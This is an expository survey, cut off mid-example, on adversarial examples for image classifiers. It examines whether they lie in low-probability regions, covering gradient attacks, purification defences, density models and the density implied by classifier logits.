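# Adversarial examples and the probability density implied by image classifiers

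## Background: classifiers, small perturbations and probability density

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as cat, ship or truck. The best ones rarely err on ordinary photographs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a record of 99.5% of test images correct on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. Yet such a classifier can fail on images that a person could hardly tell from the ones it gets right. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately changed by a small amount to make a classifier mislabel it.

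Researchers have offered several explanations of why adversarial examples exist. *Likelihood Landscapes* (Lin, Mittapalli and colleagues, 2020) sets out one based on probability. According to this explanation, an adversarial example is close to natural images but in a region where natural images almost never occur, and a classifier resists attack better if the probability density implied by its outputs changes little around each image. Judging this explanation requires some terms from statistics and the study of attacks on classifiers.

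### From pixels to class probabilities

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. Each image is therefore a point in a space of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. Image files store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255. Classifiers usually divide these values by 255, so every coordinate lies between 0 and 1.

A classifier is a function from that space to a short list of raw scores, one per class. These scores are the logits, and f_y(x) stands for the logit of class y on image x. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit. Because logits can be any real numbers, a further step called softmax turns them into class probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the total:

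p(y|x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs the logits (5, 1, 0). Their exponentials are about 148.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 152.1, so the class probabilities are about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. Adding 100 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, since softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but it would multiply the sum of the exponentials by e^100. The density account depends on this sum, which is only a by-product in classification.

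Training needs a measure of error, and the usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class:

L(x, y) = −log p(y|x) = −f_y(x) + log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

In the example, the loss is 0.025 if the first class is correct and 4.02 if the second is. Training adjusts the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its outputs, until the average loss over many labelled images is low. The loss measures only how well the network predicts the label given the image. It has no term for how common the image itself is, which is one reason to be surprised that a classifier would contain any information about this.

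### The perturbation budget

A definition of adversarial examples must specify how large the perturbation can be. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) start with an image x that the classifier labels correctly. A second image x* is an adversarial example if its largest logit belongs to a wrong class, it is a valid image with every coordinate between 0 and 1, and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget.

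The most common way to measure the distance is to take the largest change to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm). The standard budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each colour value may move by up to eight levels, about 3% of its range. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust classifiers, adopted this budget, along with 4/255 for the larger photographs in ImageNet. It also has a separate ranking for ordinary straight-line (ℓ2) distance, with a budget of 0.5. If all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image move by the full 8/255, the image travels a straight-line distance of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

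The budget is meant to be small enough that the true label never changes, and it usually is, but not always. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the images that had fooled their most robust network. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, so a classifier that matched human judgement would score around 90% under attack.

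Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong answer that the attacker picked beforehand, such as "truck" for a picture of a cat. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*), so papers that propose defences usually report resistance to untargeted attacks.

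### Two ways to find an adversarial example

Most attacks assume that the attacker has full access to the network, a setting known as white-box. The attacker can then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇_x L. This is a list of 3,072 numbers, each of which gives the rate at which the loss rises as one coordinate increases. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, keeps only the signs of these numbers and moves every coordinate by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

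x* = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

Goodfellow and his co-authors used a linear score, a weighted sum of the coordinates, to explain why so crude a step works. If there are n coordinates and the weights have average size m, a step of ε along the signs of the weights changes the score by ε × m × n. This change grows with the number of coordinates, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. With n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and weights of size 0.1, the change is about 9.6, more than the winning class's lead of 4 in the example above. If the steps had random signs instead, most of their effects would cancel and the typical change would be about 0.17. Random and chosen perturbations of equal size can therefore have very different effects, so measurements along random directions may not show how much an attack would change the score.

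Real networks are only roughly linear, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

x_{t+1} = Proj(x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Proj clips each coordinate to stay within the budget around the original image and between 0 and 1. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. A targeted version of either attack takes steps that reduce the loss for a chosen wrong class.

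Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard tool with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended in many different places but with very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better.

### Adversarial training, and how to test a defence

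The most successful defence follows directly from the attacks. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the network as it learns and trains on those, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a problem with two layers, in which θ stands for the network's weights and δ for the perturbation:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

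The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, applied to whatever the attack finds.

Goodfellow and colleagues showed early on that the choice of perturbation matters in adversarial training. They trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, giving equal weight to the losses on clean and FGSM examples, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error rate was still 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. However, Mądry and colleagues found that when larger perturbations were allowed, a network trained on FGSM examples could overfit to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and have no resistance to PGD, so they trained on PGD examples.

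Their CIFAR-10 network shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly under a stated attack within a stated perturbation size, so a figure means little if the attack isn't named. True robust accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, and any actual attack may miss adversarial examples that exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true figure, as Croce and colleagues stress.

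Some networks cause attacks to fail without being any more robust. If a network gives the correct class a probability of almost exactly 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD cannot use it to choose a direction. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of the classifier's decisions. A defence that does something similar by accident will look strong against PGD but fail against an attacker who rescales the logits.

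Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, now the standard test battery, to address this problem. It runs four attacks and counts a model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits does not affect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. Croce and Hein ran the battery on 49 published models with deterministic defences. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, and more than ten points lower for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy attack and 0.00% against the PGD attack with the other loss. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was only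 three points below its reported figure.

A fixed set of attacks is still only a minimum test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Even adaptive attacks can be too weak if the tester gives up too early. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen published defences they re-examined, although nearly all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. The RobustBench site therefore treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

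The problem remains open by these standards. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from RobustBench, the mean robust accuracy at 8/255 is 53.44%. The best model correctly classifies 93.6% of clean images and 75.28% under attack, so for nearly one test image in five, the attack still changes a correct classification to a wrong one.

### Density, log-likelihood and bits per dimension

The density account uses a probability density to express how likely an image is. The density gives every point x a number p(x) that is zero or positive, and its integral over the whole space is 1. The probability of a region is the integral of the density over that region. A single point therefore has probability zero, though its density can exceed 1. For example, a coordinate spread evenly between 0 and 0.1 has density 10 throughout that interval. When researchers call an image "improbable", they usually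 mean that its density is low.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a point can have very high probability density and still be unlike any sample one would ever draw. For example, the density of the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is highest at the centre, where it is roughly e^1536 times the density at a typical sample. Yet practically no samples fall near the centre, because the region around it has so little volume.

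Numbers of this size are hard to work with except as logarithms. The log-likelihood of an image under a model is log p(x), and if the log-likelihoods of two images differ by 1, one image has about 2.7 times the density of the other. Some models give the density only up to an unknown constant factor. This factor cancels when we subtract the log-likelihoods of two images under the same model, but not when the log-likelihoods come from different models.

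Models trained separately from a classifier to assign a probability density or likelihood to images, called density models here, usually have their results reported in bits per dimension. For an image stored in whole levels, this is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, divided by the number of coordinates D:

bits per dimension = −log₂ P(x) / D

Fewer bits per dimension mean a more probable image. A model that treats all 256 levels of every coordinate as equally likely scores exactly 8. For a density p over coordinates scaled to the range 0 to 1, the score is approximately 8 − log₂ p(x) / D. Dividing by D makes large differences in probability look small. On a CIFAR-10 image, a gap of 0.1 bits per dimension is 307 bits in total, or a factor of about 10^92 in probability.

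### The account in four claims

With these terms the account of Lin and colleagues comes apart into four claims, which need different kinds of evidence.

1. **Adversarial examples lie in low-probability regions.** They are close to natural images, but the density of natural images is low where they lie. Goodfellow and colleagues had already suggested in 2014 that classifiers fail at points without high probability in the data distribution. The claim is about the distribution of images and would be true or false whatever classifier one used.

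2. **A classifier implies a density that shows this.** The sum of the exponentials of the logits, 152.1 in the example above, serves as a density up to an unknown constant. Researchers still read logits in this way, for instance in *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026). Whether the resulting density has much to do with the true distribution of images is a separate matter.

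3. **Robust classifiers have a flatter density.** Around a test image, the implied density changes less for a classifier that resists attack than for an ordinary one. This is a correlation, and one can check it by measuring existing classifiers.

4. **Flattening the density makes a classifier robust.** This is a claim about cause, and a correlation cannot establish it. The direct test is to train a classifier for flatness and then attack it.

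## Whether adversarial examples lie in low-probability regions near the data

Adversarial examples could be improbable under any of three densities. The first is the true distribution of images, which depends on the scenes, cameras and human selection behind a collection like CIFAR-10. Nobody can evaluate this density, because researchers have only samples from it. The second is the density estimated by a density model trained on the same images. The third is the implied density, which comes from the classifier's own logits and need not resemble the other two. The claim that adversarial examples are improbable is about the true distribution, but the evidence in this section comes from density models used to approximate it. Any result could therefore be due to the images themselves or to errors in the density model.

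### From a possible explanation to a known property

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first suggested this idea in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), though only as a "possible explanation". In their account, the set of adversarial examples has "extremely low probability", so it almost never turns up in a test set, but it is dense, like the rational numbers, so nearly every test image has an adversarial example close to it. "Dense" is used here in the topological sense and does not mean high probability density.

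*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) turns the analogy into a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier passes every random test, even though there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to each test number. The paper then asks why training would give a deep network such a strange decision rule, which the analogy does not explain. In the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, the errors fill broad connected regions instead of scattered pockets.

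Later papers stated the claim without the hedge. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) listed low probability first among the "known properties" of the regions where adversarial examples lie, but they took it from earlier work and did not measure it. Lin and colleagues also described it as known in the abstract of their 2020 paper. The meaning of the claim changed too. Szegedy and his co-authors wrote about the total probability of a set, whereas later authors usually mean the density at each point, and one can be low while the other is high.

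Ma and colleagues measured local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. If data lie on a surface of m dimensions, the number of neighbours within distance r grows roughly as r^m. If F(r) is the share of the data within distance r, then r · F′(r) / F(r) gives m. A perturbation can push an image off the surface in any direction, so an adversarial example should appear to have a higher-dimensional neighbourhood. In their illustration, two points had the same number of neighbours at the same average distance and the same estimated density (0.92), but dimensionalities of about 1.5 and 4.4.

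This is an argument that density is the wrong thing to measure, so it lends little support to the low-probability claim. Dimensionality also has weaknesses. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found that dimensionality no longer picked out adversarial examples if the attacker had made them with a different network.

### Why a tiny step can be very improbable

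A change too small to notice can make an image much less probable because natural images vary a great deal in some directions and very little in most others. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so a perturbation that adds fine-grained differences between them produces patterns that photographs rarely contain.

Suppose that images vary independently and normally along 3,000 such directions, each with a standard deviation σ of 0.02. If an image starts z standard deviations from the mean in one direction, a move of δ changes its log density by

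−δ² / (2σ²) − zδ / σ

With δ = 8/255, the first term is −1.23. Over 3,000 directions, this adds up to about −3,700 nats (units of natural logarithms), or 1.7 bits per dimension for a CIFAR-10 image. If the signs of the moves are unrelated to where the image started, the second term is positive as often as negative, so it mostly cancels and typically adds or subtracts only 86 nats in total.

This calculation does not depend on whether the perturbation fools a classifier. Random signs lower the log density by about 3,700 nats, and so do FGSM's signs, as long as they are unrelated to the image's position z.

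An attacker could instead move the image towards the mean in every direction, by at most 8/255 and never past the mean, which would raise its log density by about 1,400 nats. The images within the same budget therefore range from far less probable than the original to far more probable. How a perturbation affects density depends mostly on how the attacker chose it.

The more probable images would also be unusual. In the earlier example of a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples lie in a thin shell, called the typical set, about 55 units from the centre, give or take 0.7. A point halfway to the centre is as atypical as one far outside the shell, but a test that flags only low density would miss it because its density is higher than that of any sample one would ever draw.

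A two-sided test, which also flags images whose density is too high, would catch that point. It would be less effective against a deliberate attack, because an attacker who can raise or lower the log density can also aim for the typical value.

### Measuring adversarial examples with a density model

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, tested the claim with a PixelCNN. This density model goes through an image one colour value at a time, row by row, and predicts each value from those before it:

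p(x) = Π_i p(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

Each factor is a softmax over the 256 possible levels, so the product of the factors is an exact probability for the whole image. The model learned only from clean CIFAR-10 images and had no information about any classifier or attack.

The team then perturbed test images by up to 8 levels out of 255. They used random noise and four attacks against a ResNet, a common type of deep network, which had about 92% accuracy on clean images. The perturbed images had systematically lower log-likelihoods. To decide whether a single image x' was unusual, they ranked it against the N training images:

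p-value = (1 + number of training images no more probable than x') / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an image less probable than all of them gets a p-value of 1/50,001. Clean test images had p-values spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected if the model had learned the distribution rather than just the training images. The p-values of attacked images were clearly not uniform. The test worked best on random noise, FGSM and an iterative attack much like PGD. It was weaker against two attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

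The result for random noise fits the claim poorly. The PixelCNN scored only 175 of the 10,000 clean test images above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 9,874 of the same images after random noise. The ResNet still classified 87.3% of the noisy images correctly. Its accuracy was 0% on images from the iterative attack, which the PixelCNN also rated as improbable.

Song and colleagues replied that nothing in the training data makes a classifier robust to noise, and that networks just happen to be. To support this, they described a second classifier that agrees with the ResNet below 4.5 bits per dimension and gives a random label above it. By their calculation, it would classify about 90.6% of clean images correctly, almost as many as the original, but only about 11.0% of noisy ones.

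The example does show that a classifier's accuracy on clean images is almost no guide to its behavior where density is low. But in the example, low density allows errors without causing them. Real networks classify one kind of improbable image well and fail completely on another. Explaining this difference requires another factor, such as the way many small changes add up when their signs match those of the network's weights.

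### Adversarial examples that a density model finds likely

None of those attacks was designed to keep the image probable. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) examined what happens when an attacker tries to do so. Its PixelCNN gave CIFAR-10 test images an average of 3.02 bits per dimension. A detector that rejected every image above 4.68 wrongly rejected 1% of clean images and caught 99.7% of adversarial examples made with PGD at a budget of 8/255. That threshold is 1.66 bits per dimension above the clean average, about the size of the drop in the worked example above.

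They then searched instead for images that were both misclassified and likely under the PixelCNN. With the same threshold, the detector caught 0% of the new adversarial examples, which tended to have a higher likelihood than the clean images they came from.

This is strong evidence against the claim, as Song and his co-authors stated it, that adversarial examples mainly lie in low-probability regions whatever the attack. Ordinary adversarial examples have low density under a PixelCNN because ordinary attacks change images without regard to density, and almost any such change lowers it.

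A supporter of the claim could answer that the PixelCNN overestimates the density of the new images, and that their true density is low. This can't be ruled out, but it would also weaken the evidence for the claim, which came from the same kind of model. If someone can deliberately choose images that a PixelCNN scores wrongly, its scores are not a reliable guide to the true density of adversarial examples.

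### Purification as a test of the claim

Another way to test whether low density causes a classifier's errors is to move a misclassified image to a nearby point of higher density. If low density caused the error, the move should restore the correct label. Defences that move images this way before classifying them are called purification defences.

PixelDefend, one of them, goes through the colour values in order and replaces each with the one to which the PixelCNN assigns the highest probability given the values before it, changing none by more than 16 levels. This only approximates the most probable image within the limit, which would take far too much computation to find.

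Song and colleagues reported that accuracy under the strongest attack at 8/255 rose from 32% to 70%, but the two figures come from different classifiers. The 70% is for a network trained on FGSM examples, with images first passed through a version of PixelDefend that leaves them unchanged if they are already probable enough. It was compared with a network trained on examples from the iterative attack, without purification, which reached 32%. The effect of purification alone is clearer with an ordinary ResNet, whose accuracy rose from 0% to 46% under attack and fell from 92% to 85% on clean images.

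The attacks in these experiments targeted the classifier without its purifier. The team also tried to attack both together, but the gradients vanished as they were propagated back through the long purification process. Uesato and colleagues avoided gradients and estimated good directions by trying small changes to the input. Accuracy fell from 75% to 10%, though they had rebuilt PixelDefend with a different optimiser, so the exact figures might not apply to the original. By contrast, their adversarially trained network had 47% accuracy under PGD, and there were only 0.2% of images on which PGD failed and the gradient-free search succeeded.

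After purification moved the images towards higher density, about nine in ten still had the wrong label. A stronger density model might do better, and most recent work on purification uses diffusion models.

### Diffusion-based purification in 2025 and 2026

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove random noise from images. *PurSAMERE* (2026) notes that a network that learns to remove small amounts of noise also learns the score, which is the gradient of the training data's log density with respect to the image. Denoising therefore tends to move an image towards higher density.

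DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds enough noise to an image to drown out a small perturbation and then denoises it. If the model were perfect, the probability of getting the purified image x̂ from an input x would be proportional to

p(x̂) · exp( −α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)) )

where α lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as more noise goes in. The output should thus be probable and also reasonably close to the input. It is hard to think of a procedure better suited to the low-probability claim.

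DiffPure's first evaluation put its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 70.64%, but it is difficult to attack properly. The attacker needs gradients through dozens of denoising steps. Each run also uses fresh random noise, so the purifier that the attacker prepares for is never quite the one that processes the image. Later studies have dealt with these problems in different ways:

- *ADBM* (2024) used exact gradients and averaged them over many random runs.
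- Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found and fixed errors in earlier gradient code. They also purified each attacked image ten times, since a single lucky run says little about a random defence.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, gave the attacker the random numbers that the purifier would use. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, did the same with their own implementation.

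| Test on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation with estimated gradients | 70.64% | Nie and colleagues |
| Exact gradients, averaged over random runs | 45.83% | *ADBM* |
| Corrected gradients, one purification per image | 48.05% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Corrected gradients, majority vote of ten purifications | 39.45% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Corrected gradients, failure if any of ten purifications fails | 17.19% | Kassis and colleagues |
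| Attacker knows the random numbers | 23.7% | Liu and Wei |
| Attacker knows the random numbers | 16.8% | Liu and colleagues |

The 17.19% is the relevant figure for someone running a spam filter, since a sender can keep resubmitting the same image until one attempt gets through. For the density claim, the last two rows are the most informative, because they remove the protection that comes from the attacker's uncertainty and leave only what purification itself achieves. The remaining robustness is well above zero but much lower than the first evaluation suggested. In Liu and Wei's experiments, accuracy was 71.9% when the attacker didn't know the random numbers, so about two thirds of the apparent robustness came from randomness.

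The same study also measured how far purified images are from the clean originals. On average, purification increased the straight-line distance from 1.08 to 3.64, so it did not undo the perturbation. Purification might still work by making attacked images look more like natural images in general, without restoring the originals. By a standard measure of the difference between two collections of images, it did bring attacked images closer to clean ones as a group. But across methods and settings, a closer match did not consistently go with higher robustness.

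How strongly the purifier pulled neighbouring images together did predict robustness. With its randomness fixed, the purifier shrank a neighbourhood of radius 1.00 to a radius of 0.24, so an image and its perturbed version came out nearly the same. A weak setting that shrank small perturbations to 55% of their size gave 0.1% robust accuracy, and a strong one that shrank them to 20% gave 35.3%.

Liu and Wei trace this contraction to the score field, whose vectors converge on regions of high density. Density therefore plays a different part in the defence from the one the claim suggests, because the purifier reduces the differences between a clean image and its neighbours whether or not the neighbours were improbable. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by mapping how purifiers respond to local changes. The purifiers seldom restored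 the response to the original clean image, and more often suppressed perturbations or redirected them in a consistent direction.

Papers still report high figures. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) reports 89.07% for its own method at 8/255, but its attack computes gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged. Under the same attack, DiffPure scores 81.45%, far above any figure in the table. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this gradient approximation works reasonably well for mild filters such as blurring or JPEG compression but breaks down for diffusion models, which change even clean images considerably. The 89.07% is therefore weak evidence that the newer method is robust.

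Other recent attacks don't use the usual limit on the change per pixel. Kassis and colleagues made smooth changes spread over many pixels and limited them by a measure of visual similarity. This reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 3%, even with majority voting. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under this attack and better results for its own variant. These figures are not comparable with those at 8/255. They also don't show that purification is especially vulnerable, because the same attack cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 0.78%.

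*DiffBreak* offers a theoretical reason for the failures. The formula for ideal purification assumes that the score is correct everywhere, but the score comes from a neural network, and an attacker can find inputs for which that network is also wrong. If so, the poor results are evidence against the density model at least as much as against the claim about true density, though purification still has not confirmed that claim.

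### When unrelated images look more probable

Density models can fail even without an attacker. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that these models can assign higher likelihood, on average, to images from an unrelated dataset than to images of the kind they were trained on. Low likelihood is therefore an unreliable sign that an image differs from the training data.

Nalisnick and his co-authors looked for the cause in how much each dataset varies. A normal distribution shows how this could work. Suppose a model has correctly learned a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions and is then given data with the same centre but half the spread. The new data have a log-density about 1,150 nats higher on average, or 0.54 bits per dimension, because they lie closer to the peak. The higher density is correct, but the new data are not typical of the distribution, and a test of typicality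 would reject them.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, also blame the training objective. They studied models that learn a separate density for each class and then choose the class whose density is highest for the image. To test whether such a model assigns low density to the region between two classes, such as cats and trucks, as one might expect, they blended pairs of real images from different classes in varying proportions.

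On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the blends became much less likely than real images. Every blend passed as a real image for only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were slightly more likely than real images on average. All blends from 1,179 pairs passed the detector, even though it rejected about a fifth of real test images.

Their explanation is that the label makes up very little of the information in a photograph. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to saves at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, while their CIFAR-10 model needed about 3.5 bits per dimension, or nearly 11,000 bits per image. A model trained for likelihood therefore improves almost entirely by predicting textures and backgrounds rather than by separating the classes. In MNIST, the digit accounts for much more of the variation between images.

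To test this, they replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with pieces of CIFAR-10 images. The classifier still got 98% of the digits right, but blends of two images were again as likely as real ones. A background that was difficult to model was enough to produce the failure. The variance explanation may apply here too, since averaging two photographs tends to reduce contrast and fine detail.

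The weakness made the CIFAR-10 models easy to attack. Fetaya and colleagues adapted two existing attacks to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. One, which follows gradients from the original image, succeeded on only 3% to 6% of images. The other, which starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves towards the original, succeeded on every image. This second attack never succeeded on MNIST, presumably because it had to cross a region to which the model correctly assigned low probability. Someone who tried only the gradient-based attack would have concluded that low density was a good way to recognise adversarial examples on CIFAR-10.

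### A nearly perfect density model would not be enough

All these experiments leave room for the hope that a better model would vindicate the claim. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a counterexample to show that this need not happen. It has two classes, A and B, in a space of d dimensions:

- Nearly all of class A lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1 + Δ. A small share λ₁ lies in the ball inside it.
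- Nearly all of class B lies far away, between radius 2 and radius 3. An even smaller share λ₂ lies in the same ball.

Because λ₁ is much larger than λ₂, a point in the ball probably belongs to class A. Suppose a model matches the distribution of class B exactly but spreads class A evenly over the combined volume of the ball and the shell. In high dimensions, almost all of this volume is in the shell, so the model's distribution for class A is nearly correct too. However, the model puts so little of class A's probability in the ball that it assigns every point there to class B.

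Let d = 3,072, Δ = 0.01, λ₁ = 1/1,000 and λ₂ = 1/1,000,000. The ball then has about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the combined volume. On average, the model's log-likelihood is only about 0.01 nats per image below the true one, a far smaller gap than any real density model could achieve. Yet almost half of all images, those of class A in the shell, are classified correctly but can be moved by a step of at most 0.01 into the ball, where the model labels them B. This step raises the density under the model by a factor of about 20 million, so a detector that looks for low likelihood would never flag the moved images.

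The true density also increases, by a factor of about 20 billion, so these adversarial examples are not low-density points. The ball as a whole has a probability of only 0.05%, because its volume is so small. The example shows that a region can have a higher density than the places where most test images lie, even though test images hardly ever fall in it. The example is artificial, however, and doesn't show that photographs have this structure.

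The original suggestion, made in 2013, was that the set of adversarial examples has a low total probability, and this still holds. It follows almost automatically from high accuracy. A classifier that gets 99.5% of natural images right makes its mistakes on a set with a total probability of about 0.5%, wherever that set lies and whatever the density within it.

The stronger claim, that every adversarial example has a low density, is false for the density models researchers have tested, and no one has proved it in general for the true distribution. The measurements support a weaker claim, that a perturbation chosen without regard to density, whether an attack or harmless noise, will usually produce an image to which a good density model assigns a low likelihood. Under the density models available so far, low density is neither necessary nor sufficient for a classifier to fail.

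## How a classifier's outputs define an energy and a density

Using a PixelCNN or a diffusion model to estimate how probable an image is requires training a separate network. Lin and colleagues instead derived the density from the classifier itself, with an older way of writing probability densities called the energy-based model.

### Energy-based models

An energy-based model assigns each image x a single number E(x), its energy. The lower the energy, the higher the density:

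p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

The formula comes from statistical physics, where states with lower energy are more likely. Almost any function that returns one number per image can serve as the energy, as long as Z is finite. An energy-based model doesn't have to predict colour values one at a time, as a PixelCNN does, because dividing by Z normalises the density.

However, nobody can compute Z for images. For CIFAR-10, the integral runs over 3,072 dimensions, and even a sum over every possible image file of that size would have 256^3,072 terms, or about 10^7,398. Random sampling doesn't help much, because nearly all random points are noise and would miss the small regions that may contribute most of the total.

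Like any constant factor, Z cancels when we compare a clean image x with its adversarial version x*:

log p(x*) − log p(x) = E(x) − E(x*)

The right-hand side is the energy gap. It is positive if the attack made the image more probable under the model and negative if the attack made the image less probable.

### From logits to a density

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that a classifier's logits can serve as energies without any change to the network. They start by treating the logit of class y as minus the energy of the pair (x, y), which defines a joint density over images and labels:

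p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, with joint energy E(x, y) = −f_y(x)

Here Z sums over the classes as well as integrating over images. To get the density of the image alone, they add up the joint density over all K classes:

p(x) = Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) / Z, with marginal energy E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

This p(x) is the implied density. Dividing the joint density by it gives the probability of the label given the image:

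p(y|x) = p(x, y) / p(x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Z has cancelled, and the result is ordinary softmax. The classifier therefore makes exactly the same predictions as before.

Earlier researchers used each logit to define a separate density p(x|y) for images of one class. Each class then has its own unknown normalizing constant. These constants don't cancel when classes are compared, so such a model needs extra parameters before it can classify. A single constant Z shared by all pairs of image and label does cancel, so the model can classify without extra parameters.

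Unlike the softmax probabilities, the implied density depends on the overall level of the logits, and the largest logit mostly determines that level. The sum of K exponentials is between one and K times its largest term, so with ten classes E(x) lies between minus the largest logit and log 10 (about 2.3) below that. An image therefore has high implied density roughly when the classifier gives some class a high logit.

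### Two useful identities

In terms of energies, the cross-entropy loss becomes

L(x, y) = −f_y(x) + log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) = E(x, y) − E(x)

*Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) uses this identity to study attacks. The loss can't be negative, so the joint energy E(x, y) is never below the marginal energy E(x), and the two are nearly equal when the classifier is confident and correct. An attack that raises the loss must widen the difference between them, either by raising E(x, y), by lowering E(x), or by moving both in the same direction by different amounts. We therefore can't tell from the loss alone whether a successful attack made the image more or less probable.

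The other identity describes how the implied density changes as the image changes. Z is the same for every image, so it drops out of the gradient, and the chain rule gives

∇_x log p(x) = Σ_k [exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))] · ∇_x f_k(x) = Σ_k p(k|x) ∇_x f_k(x)

The gradient of the log implied density is the average of the logit gradients, weighted by class probability. It can't be longer than the longest of those gradients, and it can be much shorter if they point in different directions.

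When a classifier is confident, one logit dominates this average. In the earlier example, the logits (5, 1, 0) give class probabilities of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the first logit at a rate of 2, lowers the second at a rate of 10 and leaves the third unchanged. The log density then rises at a rate of 0.976 × 2 − 0.018 × 10, or about 1.77. The second logit changes five times as fast as the first but has little effect on the density because its class probability is small.

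### Two attacks with opposite effects on density

In the same example, the density can rise or fall when the label changes. Suppose class 1 is correct. One attack changes the logits from (5, 1, 0) to (2, 3, 0), and another changes them to (4, 9, 0). Both attacks give class 2 the largest logit.

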